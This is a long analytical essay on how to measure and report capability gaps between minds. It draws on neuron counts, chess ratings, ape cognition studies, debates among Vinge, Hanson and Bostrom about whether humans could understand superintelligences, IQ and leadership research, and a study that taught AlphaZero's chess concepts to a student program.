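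Counting neurons is a way to compare species without testing them. Common estimates are about 70 million neurons for a mouse, 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 86 billion for a human. The chimpanzee has 400 times as many as the mouse, while the human has only three times as many as the chimpanzee. If one subtracts instead of dividing, the gap between chimpanzee and human is about twice as wide as the one between mouse and chimpanzee. Neither the ratio nor the difference is a good measure of ability, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

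### Yudkowsky's diagram

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes two lines he often drew when he lectured on the intelligence explosion. The first shows intelligence as it appears in everyday life, with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. The second adds a mouse and a chimpanzee. It puts the village idiot and Einstein almost together, well ahead of the chimpanzee, and extends far past Einstein.

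Yudkowsky's main reason is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some small genetic advantages, which Yudkowsky compares to tuning an engine, but any human brain differs far more in design from a chimpanzee's than from another human's. He thinks people overlook this because they deal socially only with other people. A chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot, and our descendants might not see much difference either.

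He also argues that minds could be much better than Einstein's. The human brain evolved for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, so it does science badly, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, but nobody has nearly that many. This is a reason to think that much better minds are possible, but it doesn't help measure the gap between Einstein and the village idiot.

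The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture. When he was twelve, he had read about "Jupiter Brains", computers the size of a planet, and next to those Einstein looked ordinary. He admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

Readers raised more specific problems in comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared. One remarked that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The reader meant this as support, but if even mice have the same parts, a list of parts cannot show that chimpanzees are far from us. Another accepted the order of the points but asked what unit the distances between them were measured in. Einstein might be 20% smarter than the reader, or three times as smart, or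 ten times, and each answer could be right on some scale.

Anna Salamon, also commenting there, separated two scales that the diagram combines, how much design effort it takes to build a mind and what the mind can accomplish. The distance from chimpanzee to human is obviously immense on the first scale compared with the differences among humans, because the genetic changes took so much longer to evolve. She found this less obvious on the second scale, especially if one compares achievements by subtraction instead of by ratio.

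Yudkowsky granted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would give very different pictures. He pointed out that anyone can put Einstein as far ahead as they like by choosing a biased enough scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He wanted to measure whatever in a mind produces achievements. If one clone of Einstein spent his life in an asylum while another did physics, their records would differ enormously although their minds were the same. That is a good reason to compare people under similar conditions. But nobody can observe the source of achievements directly, so he still has to infer it from some scale of performance.

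### How wide the human range is

*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collects evidence that the human range is wide compared with the range of ability below it. It points out that people's ability at a given task is spread all the way from none to world-champion level. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. These comparisons leave out most of humanity, since few people work in laboratories or enter the Putnam. They also mix ability with training and motivation, as AI Impacts partly acknowledges.

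The other evidence comes from machines. If the human range is a thin band, a program that catches up with a weak human player should overtake the best one soon afterwards. AI Impacts found that this usually took decades:

- In chess, programs needed roughly forty years to get from a rating of 1300 to 2800, about the level of a world champion.
- In Go, they needed about 25 years to cover most of the human range.
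- In checkers, a 1952 program could challenge a respectable amateur, and it was 1994 before one beat the second-highest-rated player ever.
- In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they went from the lower champion level to beating the best human in two or three years, but AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

Most of these are board games, and AI Impacts warns that other abilities may behave differently. Years are also an awkward unit for a gap's width, because the time needed to cross it depends on how many people are working on the problem and how fast computers are improving. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of an Einstein, but he added that the crossing had still taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

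In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts disputes the inference that if two brains are similar, it is easy to progress from the ability of one to that of the other. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can do a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. An enthusiast who is building a car from scratch might conclude that once it can crawl, it will soon be racing. But the slow cars in the yard may be fast cars with broken fuel tanks, which already contain nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. The home-made car contains hardly any of it. Grace suggests that repairing a broken car could take something like an afternoon, while making the home-made car fast could take something like two centuries.

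The least able humans may likewise be damaged copies of the design that produced Einstein. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would vary in intelligence even if a better brain were very hard to design. Grace gives the deliberately extreme example of a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living person's. AI surpassed the abilities of dead people long ago, but did not then quickly surpass those of living people. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and said her point was that similar structure is not enough.

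Her argument convincingly rebuts the inference from anatomy, but it doesn't establish that the human range is wide. AI Impacts accepts that human variation reveals little about how fast AI will improve. The useful point for judging successors is that similar design doesn't imply similar ability. Even if the descendant's parents had only a few of her genes edited, the small number of edits wouldn't show that her abilities are close to ours.

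Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the two pictures in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, partly because of how quickly programs had improved at Go. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Alexander then concluded from Grace's longer record that such leaps were unusual.

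One of Alexander's explanations is that people play chess with a brain built for other purposes. He compares them to a girl whose parents let her powerful computer run only the building game *Minecraft*, so she has to make a calculator out of *Minecraft* blocks. The calculator's speed is a poor guide to the computer's. On this view, weak and strong players differ in how much of their brain's power they can use for chess. He then noticed that driving uses abilities built into our brains, yet that self-driving cars had seemed stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers.

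He also considered that machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, but he was surprised that their average would fall within the human range so often.

That left the possibility that the human range really is enormous. Alexander invents a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far ahead of the chimpanzee, as Yudkowsky argues, but most of the scale lies between the village idiot and Einstein, as Grace's record suggests. The closest real measure he could find was the encephalisation quotient, which relates brain size to body size. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (five against three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference (five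 units against two). Alexander did not know whether to compare ratios or differences, and there is no way to tell from the quotients alone.

### An example in chess

Chess players have a better scale than most people who compare minds. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, converts a lead in rating points into a prediction about results. If one player leads another by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

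E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.909, a lead of 800 gives 0.990 and a lead of 1,200 gives 0.999. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

AI Impacts puts a beginner's chess rating at about 800. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, had a rating of 2840 on the May 2026 list of the international chess federation, FIDE, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). The testing group CCRL publishes several rating lists for chess programs, known as engines. The engine Stockfish 18 is rated 3827 on one list (Banks, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (15th August)*) and 4103 on another (Banks, *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)*). Subtracting these ratings as if they were all on one list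 gives the following results.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Expected score of the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner and Carlsen | 2,040 | 1 point in about 126,000 games |
| Carlsen and Stockfish 18, first list | 987 | 1 point in about 290 games |
| Carlsen and Stockfish 18, second list | 1,263 | 1 point in about 1,440 games |

The best human leads a beginner by more Elo points than the engine leads the best human. But the two gaps are almost equal when measured in points per game, because the weaker side scores practically nothing in either case.

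However, subtracting these ratings is not strictly valid. Elo ratings fix only the differences between players in the same pool, a group whose members play one another or share opponents. Adding 1,000 points to everyone in the pool would leave every prediction unchanged. Carlsen earned his rating against people, while the engines earned theirs against other engines. Both engine lists also use rearranged starting positions, and Stockfish's rating differs by 276 points between them. The beginner's 800 has a similar problem, since FIDE does not publish ratings that low. The table is therefore a rough illustration, not a forecast of a match. Nobody has checked the formula at leads of 2,000 points, which would take hundreds of thousands of games.

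The game may also limit how large a gap can appear. In Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a test of 27,000 games, Stockfish 18 scored 63.8% against other engines, and 16,773 of the games were draws. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, no engine will beat an opponent that makes no mistakes. Noughts and crosses is the extreme case, because a superintelligence could not beat a careful child at it, and the result would reveal nothing about the other differences between them. An Elo lead also doesn't measure whether Carlsen could understand the engine's moves if someone explained them.

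### Whether there is a single line

The writer Kevin Kelly rejects ranking minds on a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his website The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says no scientific evidence supports any such order. Squirrels, he writes, can remember where they left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A calculator does arithmetic better than we do, and a search engine has a better memory. He expects future machines to surpass us in many respects but thinks no single machine will do everything better, because engineers always have to give up some abilities to gain others.

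Kelly is right that people can rank a squirrel and a human in either order by choosing the task, but "meaningless" is too strong. A being that did at least as well as another at every task, and better at some, would come out ahead however anyone weighted the tasks, so the comparison would not need a single scale of intelligence. Vinge's dog and its owner come close to such a case for abstract reasoning, though not for tracking a scent. Kelly's claim about trade-offs, if true, would make a complete lead over humans impossible, but it is a prediction about engineering that we can't settle by defining "smarter".

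In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments.

1. To give a being one score for general intelligence, someone has to divide up all the possible tasks, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on each and combine the results.
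2. No way of dividing and weighting the tasks is uniquely correct, since there are very many possible goals and environments.
3. One reasonable model will therefore give a score, and another model that is about as reasonable will give a very different one.
4. If abilities are only weakly correlated, any single score also throws away most of the information about what the being can do.

The fourth step explains why IQ tests can be misleading for machines even though they can be useful for people. Among people, skill at the test puzzles may correlate with other abilities. A language model can score above the human average without having those abilities, because the correlation was found only in humans.

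Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few humans would make. One of their examples is image classifiers, which identify objects reliably under a huge range of conditions but may mislabel a picture after a change too small for any person to see. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence, though critics have taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. In their view, neither a single odd failure nor a single excellent result is enough to show whether a system is highly intelligent.

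A being's familiarity depends on how closely it resembles some chosen group, so it can vary independently of the size of the capability gap. A copied human brain that ran far faster than ours would still think in a familiar way. A machine could match an average person's total score on a set of tests while getting completely different questions right and wrong. People judging whether a being is recognisably human may care more about this pattern than about the total.

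How uneven a model's abilities are can also depend on its tools. For example, a model might solve nearly every problem in a very hard mathematics test but only two thirds of a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people can solve. If its developers then connect it to the games through software that helps it keep track of its earlier moves, it might solve almost all of them.

The same model falls well short of people in the first trial and roughly matches them in the second. Anyone comparing it with humans therefore has to decide which aids count as part of the competitor. People's exam scores also depend on whether they can use notes.

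### Reporting a gap

Anyone who reports a capability gap should name the task, the scale and the reference group. The task description should include the time and tools each side had, and the scale should make clear whether the number is a difference or a ratio. The reference group matters most for claims that people repeat across generations. For example, "the descendant has an exceptional memory" could be true compared with people alive in 2026 but false compared with her classmates.

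Vinge claimed that the coming change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. This comparison doesn't include a task or a scale, so nobody can check it without first specifying which abilities of chimpanzees and humans to compare.

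## Checking whether the comparison with animals fits

Vinge's comparison between a chimpanzee and a human can still serve as an argument about understanding:

1. Superhuman beings will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees or goldfish.
2. Chimpanzees and goldfish cannot understand us.
3. We will therefore be unable to understand superhuman beings.

In 1997, Vinge gave an illustration that the philosopher Max More quotes at length in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, somebody could explain how the world worked to him within a day or two. A goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless". Twain's case matters as much as the goldfish's because it shows that a person can be baffled by a new world and still be able to learn about it.

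The argument is incomplete without a reason to think that whatever stops goldfish from understanding us, or something with the same effect, would also stop us from understanding superhumans. Anyone who uses the comparison therefore has to identify what the animals lack and show that we could lack something similar.

Vinge also used animals to make a claim about control. He wrote in his 1993 essay that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". Control doesn't depend on understanding. Dogs, for example, understand a fair amount about their owners without controlling them. Michael Nielsen, one of the 1998 commenters, mentioned bacteria, which understand nothing about people and which people have never dominated. Vinge found this example especially interesting and agreed that humans and superhumans might live in the same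 area. The comparison with animals may therefore fit for control but not for understanding, or the reverse.

### What separates people from other apes

In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or comparing quantities. Others were social, such as copying an adult's way of getting a reward out of a tube. The children and the chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68% of the physical trials, and the orangutans on 59%. On the social trials the children succeeded 74% of the time, while both ape species scored between 33% and 36%.

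Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have special skills for learning from other people, rather than being cleverer than apes at everything. Those skills later give them access to what others know. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that humans ran all the tests, so only the children dealt with a member of their own species. This may have exaggerated the social difference, but it doesn't explain why the chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical tasks, where any such handicap would also have lowered the chimpanzees' scores.

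The tie suggests that much of the difference between adults develops after the age of two and a half. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding names three traits that drive this difference: people can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate closely within their own group. His claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans is doubtful. The best-known evidence for it comes from Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who could recall where numerals had flashed on a screen for a fraction of a second, but people later matched him after practising the task.

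Language is the trait that matters most for the argument, and a bonobo named Kanzi learned a surprising amount of it. He grew up among people who spoke English to him. When he was eight, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him and a two-year-old girl, Alia, the same 660 spoken requests. Many were odd enough that Kanzi could not have learned the responses by habit, and in many trials the speaker stayed out of sight so that he could not follow a glance or a gesture. Kanzi carried out about 72% of the requests correctly and Alia about 66%.

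The linguist Robert Truswell later found a weakness in the records of Kanzi's comprehension that the overall scores don't show. When asked to fetch two things, as in "the oil and the tomato", Kanzi succeeded about a fifth of the time and Alia about two thirds. Truswell thinks this is because Kanzi understood words and their order but did not group words into phrases. Alia soon began speaking in long sentences, which Kanzi never did.

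Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that a gap of this sort appears in every area of animal thought. On their account, many animals notice relations between things they perceive, but only humans think about the roles things play in a relation. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues reviewed experiments in which animals seemed to reason about "same" and "different", and argued that the animals could have solved many of them by noticing how varied a display looked.

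Critics replied that the proposed boundary between humans and other animals keeps shifting. In a 2015 experiment by Anna Smirnova and colleagues, two hooded crows first learned to match identical cards. Without further training, they then matched a card showing two equal shapes to another card with an equal pair, and an unequal pair to another unequal pair. The result makes it harder to claim that only humans match relations. But an equal pair still looks more uniform than an unequal pair, so defenders of Penn's view can explain the crows' choices the same way they explained those of the earlier animals. Neither side has an experiment the other accepts as decisive.

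A 2025 study by Mélissa Berthet and colleagues narrowed the gap a little further. They recorded 700 calls and call combinations from wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and noted more than 300 features of the context of each. They used the context to estimate what each call meant, then checked whether the meaning of a combination depended on its parts. It did in four types of combination, and in three of those, one call seemed to modify the other, much as "bad" modifies "dancer" when "bad dancer" means someone who dances badly rather than a bad person who dances. Combinations of two calls are still much simpler than human sentences, which can contain other sentences.

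Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees weigh evidence. The animals got a clue that food was in one box, then a clue that it was in another. They tended to change their choice when the second clue was stronger and keep it when the second clue was weaker. In later trials an experimenter showed that an earlier clue had another explanation, and the chimpanzees took that into account too. Revising a belief when the evidence for it no longer holds is part of what people usually mean by reasoning.

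The claim that apes cannot understand us is too strong. Kanzi understood requests, and chimpanzees understand some of what people do and why. But no ape has learned to follow an explanation of anything as abstract as planetary motion, even after years of teaching. The comparison with superhumans requires only that apes cannot follow explanations this abstract.

Vinding adds that today's gap did not open when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as people have now, but nobody to teach them. Vinding quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam in support, but Naam makes a different claim, that *Homo sapiens* before complex symbolic reasoning would have been "totally incapable" of understanding our lives. Those people were in Twain's position if they lacked only teachers, but closer to the goldfish if they lacked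 the faculty itself. Nobody can test them, so we cannot tell from the historical record how much of the present gap is due to brains and how much to culture.

### Whether such a step can happen again

Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because we are a certain distance above them. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted systems, which cannot. Humans are already general systems. Hanson thought how well one mind understands another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. He saw no reason why someone could not explain to us any new concepts that superhuman minds required.

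Hanson's argument depends on generality being something a mind either has or lacks. Kevin Kelly, on The Technium, denies that humans have general-purpose minds. If Kelly is right, we may be able to understand some subjects but not others, as is true of apes. Hanson could point out that people have learned to reason about quantum computers, which they did not evolve to understand. But we can't tell from such successes how many other subjects people would fail to master or even notice.

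Damien Sullivan, another of the commenters, based a similar conclusion on computers. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer, given a description of the other's program and enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same by following rules. Sullivan imagined a superhuman "Power" that was born with all of human knowledge wired in and could quickly discover truths we have not reached. He thought a broad-minded human could still understand those truths, given time and data. He compared the difference between the Power and us to that between a new computer chip and an old one, and the difference between us and animals to that between a computer and a wristwatch. His "very vague thesis" was that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings share one area of comprehensibility, though he added that he might never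 know if he was wrong.

The physicist David Deutsch developed a stronger version in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers" and argues that if something can be explained at all, a person can in principle understand the explanation. On his view, other beings might have more speed or memory than us, but technology can give us both.

A person who could carry out a computation in principle may be far too slow to do it in practice. Someone who performed one elementary step every second, for 16 hours a day, over 80 years would complete about 1.7 billion steps. A processor that performs a billion steps a second does the same work in less than two seconds, and a person would need more than 2,000 lifetimes to retrace what it does in an hour. That many people could divide the work and finish it, but each would see only a fragment. Even someone who lived long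 enough to do every step might have no idea what the computation was about, because a person can follow rules without understanding their purpose.

Bostrom (2005) accepts everything Sullivan says about computers and still compares our position with that of the great apes. He writes that we fail at some things because "we lack the brainpower", and his examples are visualising a sphere in 200 dimensions and reading every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recollection and understanding. Someone who reads a book a day for 80 years finishes about 29,000, and the library holds tens of millions. He does not suppose that posthumans would think thoughts no computer could run, or have concepts that no finite sentence in our language could express.

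Bostrom's examples are differences of degree, because more time and a larger memory would close them. But they are as impassable as differences in kind for any actual person, who has only one lifetime and one brain. An unaugmented observer can therefore face Vinge's wall even if Sullivan is right that no difference in kind separates humans from higher intelligences.

A good explanation would save the observer from retracing every step. Nobody needs to follow each molecule in a gas to understand why a tyre warms up when pumped. Hanson and Deutsch both rely on superhuman reasoning having short explanations like this. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, has long argued that some processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out where they lead is to carry out the steps. In a 2025 essay on what minds with bigger brains might be like, he considers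 whether they would have more concepts and further levels of abstraction, somewhat as humans have language and cats do not. He expects irreducibility to limit those minds too. Larger brains could still find shortcuts that ours miss, and a shortcut that needs more memory than we have would be no use to us.

Vinding argues from history that the step from apes to humans was a unique "zero-to-one" difference. Humanity went from no physics to a physics that predicts the motion of the planets with great accuracy, and later science can only improve on those predictions. Nobody can again be the first to discover natural selection. He sees technology similarly. Other animals use tools, but only humans keep building on what their ancestors invented, and a successor could extend that process but could not be the first to begin it.

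These firsts are unrepeatable, but so is every first. The first animal that learned from experience also went from zero to one, and an observer at the time could have said that later animals would merely learn more. But language, which came later, was a new kind of ability. To rule out another comparable step, Vinding would need to show that abstract thought is the last ability of its kind, and the uniqueness of past steps doesn't establish that. His evidence does shift the burden of proof to anyone who predicts such a step. They should say what the new ability would be, and so far there are only guesses.

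Naam's example of a Matrioshka Brain, a computer built around an entire star, shows how far present knowledge extends. He can calculate limits on how much computing it could do, and he knows that messages between such brains would take years even at the speed of light. He also expects the information patterns inside it to compete, because its resources are finite. These points describe the conditions under which the thinking would take place, but not its content.

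The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its standard form in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of that property. A monkey may grasp properties that a rat cannot, just as we may grasp some that a monkey cannot. McGinn suggested that the link between brain and consciousness is closed to humans. This would be a difference in kind, since extra time does not help someone who cannot form the necessary concept. Sullivan's point about Turing machines does not address this claim, because a person might run a program correctly without forming the concepts needed to understand it.

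Daniel Dennett replied that McGinn's comparison with animals is poor evidence. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either. Humans do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness, or at least argue about it in detail. Dennett's reply weakens McGinn's example of consciousness more than the general idea that some subjects are closed to human minds. If a subject were closed to us as electrons are to monkeys, we would never have thought to ask about it, so nobody could name it as an example.

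Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson granted that higher technologies might allow radically different "styles of cognition". But Vinge also said that a more level-headed picture had become more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman is no greater than a human intellect, but an enormous number of unconscious processes sort and connect information beneath it, making the superhuman resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

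Such a being might be easy to talk to even if its reasoning were impossible to follow. If we asked why it had chosen one drug design over another, it might honestly answer that this one seemed right. Its conscious part would be in nearly the same position as us, since it would receive the result without seeing the work. The gap in understanding would then be between the being's conscious mind and its own unconscious processes, as it is when people recognise a face without knowing how. Neither the goldfish nor Mark Twain is a good model for this case.

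### What an observer can know without understanding

Hal Finney asked in 1998 what it would mean for an insect to understand people. Insects probably understand nothing in our sense, so the fact that they don't understand humans reveals little about humans. He proposed asking instead whether an insect's built-in model of the world, which guides what it does, works when it encounters a person.

Insects can often predict what matters to them about humans, even though they can't predict an election. A butterfly avoids large animals, which is sensible because some of the people it meets will try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have lived alongside humans for a very long time. Finney concluded that we might predict some of what posthumans will do, at a level we can follow, while having no idea of the full power of their thoughts. He thought Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection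 and evolution might be an example.

One problem with taking reassurance from insects is that natural selection fitted their behaviour to the world over many generations, by killing those whose behaviour did not fit. People who meet superhumans for the first time will have had no such preparation, and may not get many attempts. The insects around us are also the survivors. An observer that is right about everything it has dealt with so far may still be wrong about something new and important. Dodos, for example, had a model of the world that gave them no reason to run from sailors, because nothing on Mauritius had hunted them.

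In his own 1998 comment, Bostrom thought people could predict several things about a world run by superintelligences. For example, they would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if many of them competed, economic reasoning would explain part of their behaviour. He also thought anyone who knew their values could say roughly what they would try to bring about. A superintelligence that wanted only park benches, for instance, would try to make as many as possible.

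But we can know what a being wants without being able to predict what it will do. Bostrom noted that even if we knew a superintelligence was aiming for the arrangement of matter that would contain the most pleasure, it might be very hard to work out what that arrangement was. Someone who did work it out might still not know what those pleasures felt like. He accepted that posthumans' experiences could be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to goldfish. That would not prevent us from making useful predictions about their behaviour, or even about how they think.

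The 200-dimensional sphere shows how far apart these forms of knowledge can be. In three dimensions, a ball fills about 52% of the smallest cube that contains it. The corresponding fraction in *n* dimensions, when *n* is even, is

π^(n/2) / ((n/2)! × 2ⁿ).

In 200 dimensions, a ball fills only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ of the volume of the smallest cube that contains it. A student can check the calculation in a few minutes, but no one can picture the result. Even a mathematician who has worked with such spheres for years reaches it by reasoning.

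Bostrom later applied the same contrast to whole lives, arguing that chimpanzees cannot know what it is like to have human ambitions or philosophies, and that we may be equally unable to form a realistic, intuitive idea of posthuman concerns. This is probably true, but humans cannot always imagine each other's experiences either. Someone blind from birth can become an expert on the optics of colour without knowing what red looks like. Being unable to imagine another being's experience therefore does not show that the being belongs to another species, or that the two cannot understand each other in other ways.

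Even if one person can't predict what a superintelligence would do, someone else might be able to. When a member of the list said in July 1998 that nobody could assign probabilities to a superintelligence's actions, Hanson answered that he probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could.

### Telling the two sorts of gap apart

The basic human traits that den Otter appealed to are a reasonable starting point, but observers who do not yet know which traits are basic need something they can check. The cases above suggest five questions.

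1. **Does early teaching close the gap?** Adults who fail may only have missed their schooling, so the fairest test uses the young. A child from any human society can grow up to be an engineer in another. Kanzi also started young, and got as far as simple requests.
2. **Does progress continue?** Within a species, slow learners usually keep improving if they keep practising. A learner who stops at the same point whatever the teacher tries is more like an animal facing a human subject. Several teachers should try before anyone draws this conclusion, since the fault may be in the lessons.
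3. **Do notes and tools help?** If a person can follow an argument with paper but not without it, the shortage is one of memory. Paper is no help to a goldfish.
4. **Can the weaker side ask the question?** Twain could have asked how a telephone call reached someone without a wire. A monkey cannot ask about electrons. Being able to state what one does not understand is a sign that the gap resembles one within a species, though it does not guarantee that one could grasp the answer.
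5. **How much does the failure cover?** Someone who cannot learn to read music may be excellent at law. A failure that recurs in every subject that needs the same ability, as apes' difficulty with abstract explanation does, points to a gap between species.

The answers may conflict. Suppose our descendants routinely hold million-step arguments in mind all at once. People like us could ask what the arguments were about and check any single step with pencil and paper, which would make the gap resemble one within a species. But no childhood teaching would enable us to take in a whole argument, and we would get stuck at the same length each time, as if the gap were between species.

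## Testing whether the two sides can communicate directly

If people could check any single step of a million-step argument but never take in the whole, they would have communicated with the argument's makers in one sense and failed to in another. The communication test can't settle such a case until someone decides what counts as communicating.

A story from mathematics helps to separate the possibilities. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. In 1903, so the story goes, Frank Nelson Cole calculated the number by hand on a blackboard at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same answer and sat down without saying a word. His audience, who until then had only Lucas's result, could now check for themselves that the number was not prime. They still could not factor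 another number of that size, because Cole had not shown them how he found the factors, and they had no chance to ask.

| Achievement | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Being told a result | The listener can state it correctly and act on it |
| Being able to check it | The listener accepts true results and rejects false ones mixed in with them |
| Being able to use the idea on new cases | Working alone, the listener solves unseen problems that need the idea, and does better than someone who had different lessons of the same length |
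| Being able to object and be answered | The listener raises a specific difficulty, and the speaker either removes it or changes the claim |

A listener can reach a later achievement without an earlier one. For example, many children can do long division on new numbers but can't show that the method is sound. Lorrey asked only for "some means of communication", and a bonobo that fetches a tomato on request meets that requirement. The two sides need at least the third achievement to explain themselves to each other. They also need the fourth if either side is to find out where its explanation went wrong.

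### Differences in IQ

Leta Hollingworth, a New York psychologist, studied exceptionally intelligent children. In *Children Above 180 IQ*, published in 1942 after her death, she wrote that a pattern of leadership will not form, or will break up, if the leader's IQ is more than about 30 points above that of the led. This claim is the origin of the popular belief that two people cannot really communicate if their IQs differ by more than about 30 points, although she was describing whom children will follow rather than whom they can understand.

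Her scale also makes a fixed limit hard to interpret. Testers at the time calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 130 therefore performed like an average 13-year-old, and a five-year-old with the same IQ performed like an average child of six and a half. The same 30 points meant three years of development at age ten and 18 months at age five. Primary-school teachers successfully teach children to read across a much larger gap in mental age.

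In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a model of how intelligence affects a person's influence in a group. People gain influence by being more able than the other members, but lose it as fewer members can understand them. On his assumptions, the most influential person is about 18 IQ points (1.2 standard deviations) above the group's average. Simonton assumed that comprehension falls as the gap in intelligence widens, so his model isn't evidence that it does.

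John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton tested the prediction in 2017. They gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in 30 countries and asked about eight co-workers of each manager to rate the manager's leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120, close to the model's predicted peak, and then declined.

This result gives little support to a cut-off in communication, because the fitted curve peaks without a sudden drop. If the curve is symmetrical, a manager with an IQ of 135 gets the same rating as one with 105, and nobody suggests that the second manager's staff couldn't understand what they were told. The ratings also measure leadership, not comprehension, and co-workers may mark a very clever manager down for complicated plans or impatience. To find a limit on communication, researchers would have to teach the same idea across intelligence gaps of different sizes and test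 the learners on new problems.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, extends the idea to machines. He predicts a barrier for any concept that would take an IQ above 250 to understand, because no person has ever scored that high. On the modern scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10²² would reach that score, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Nobody could therefore test what someone with that score would understand. There may be a barrier, but the figure of 250 does not show where it is.

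### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a better test, because the gap between people and machines is large and an answer is easy to score. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found that many human chess concepts could be decoded from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the program has and people lack. Their study had four stages.

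1. **Finding candidates.** Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and recorded the activity inside the network at each position. They then searched for a vector *v* with as few non-zero entries as possible such that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activity in the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activity in a rejected one. Such a vector stands for something that the preferred plan increases. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
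2. **Filtering for teachability.** They collected positions in which the same vector favoured AlphaZero's plan, and used some of them to train a student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They tested it on positions that it had not seen, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
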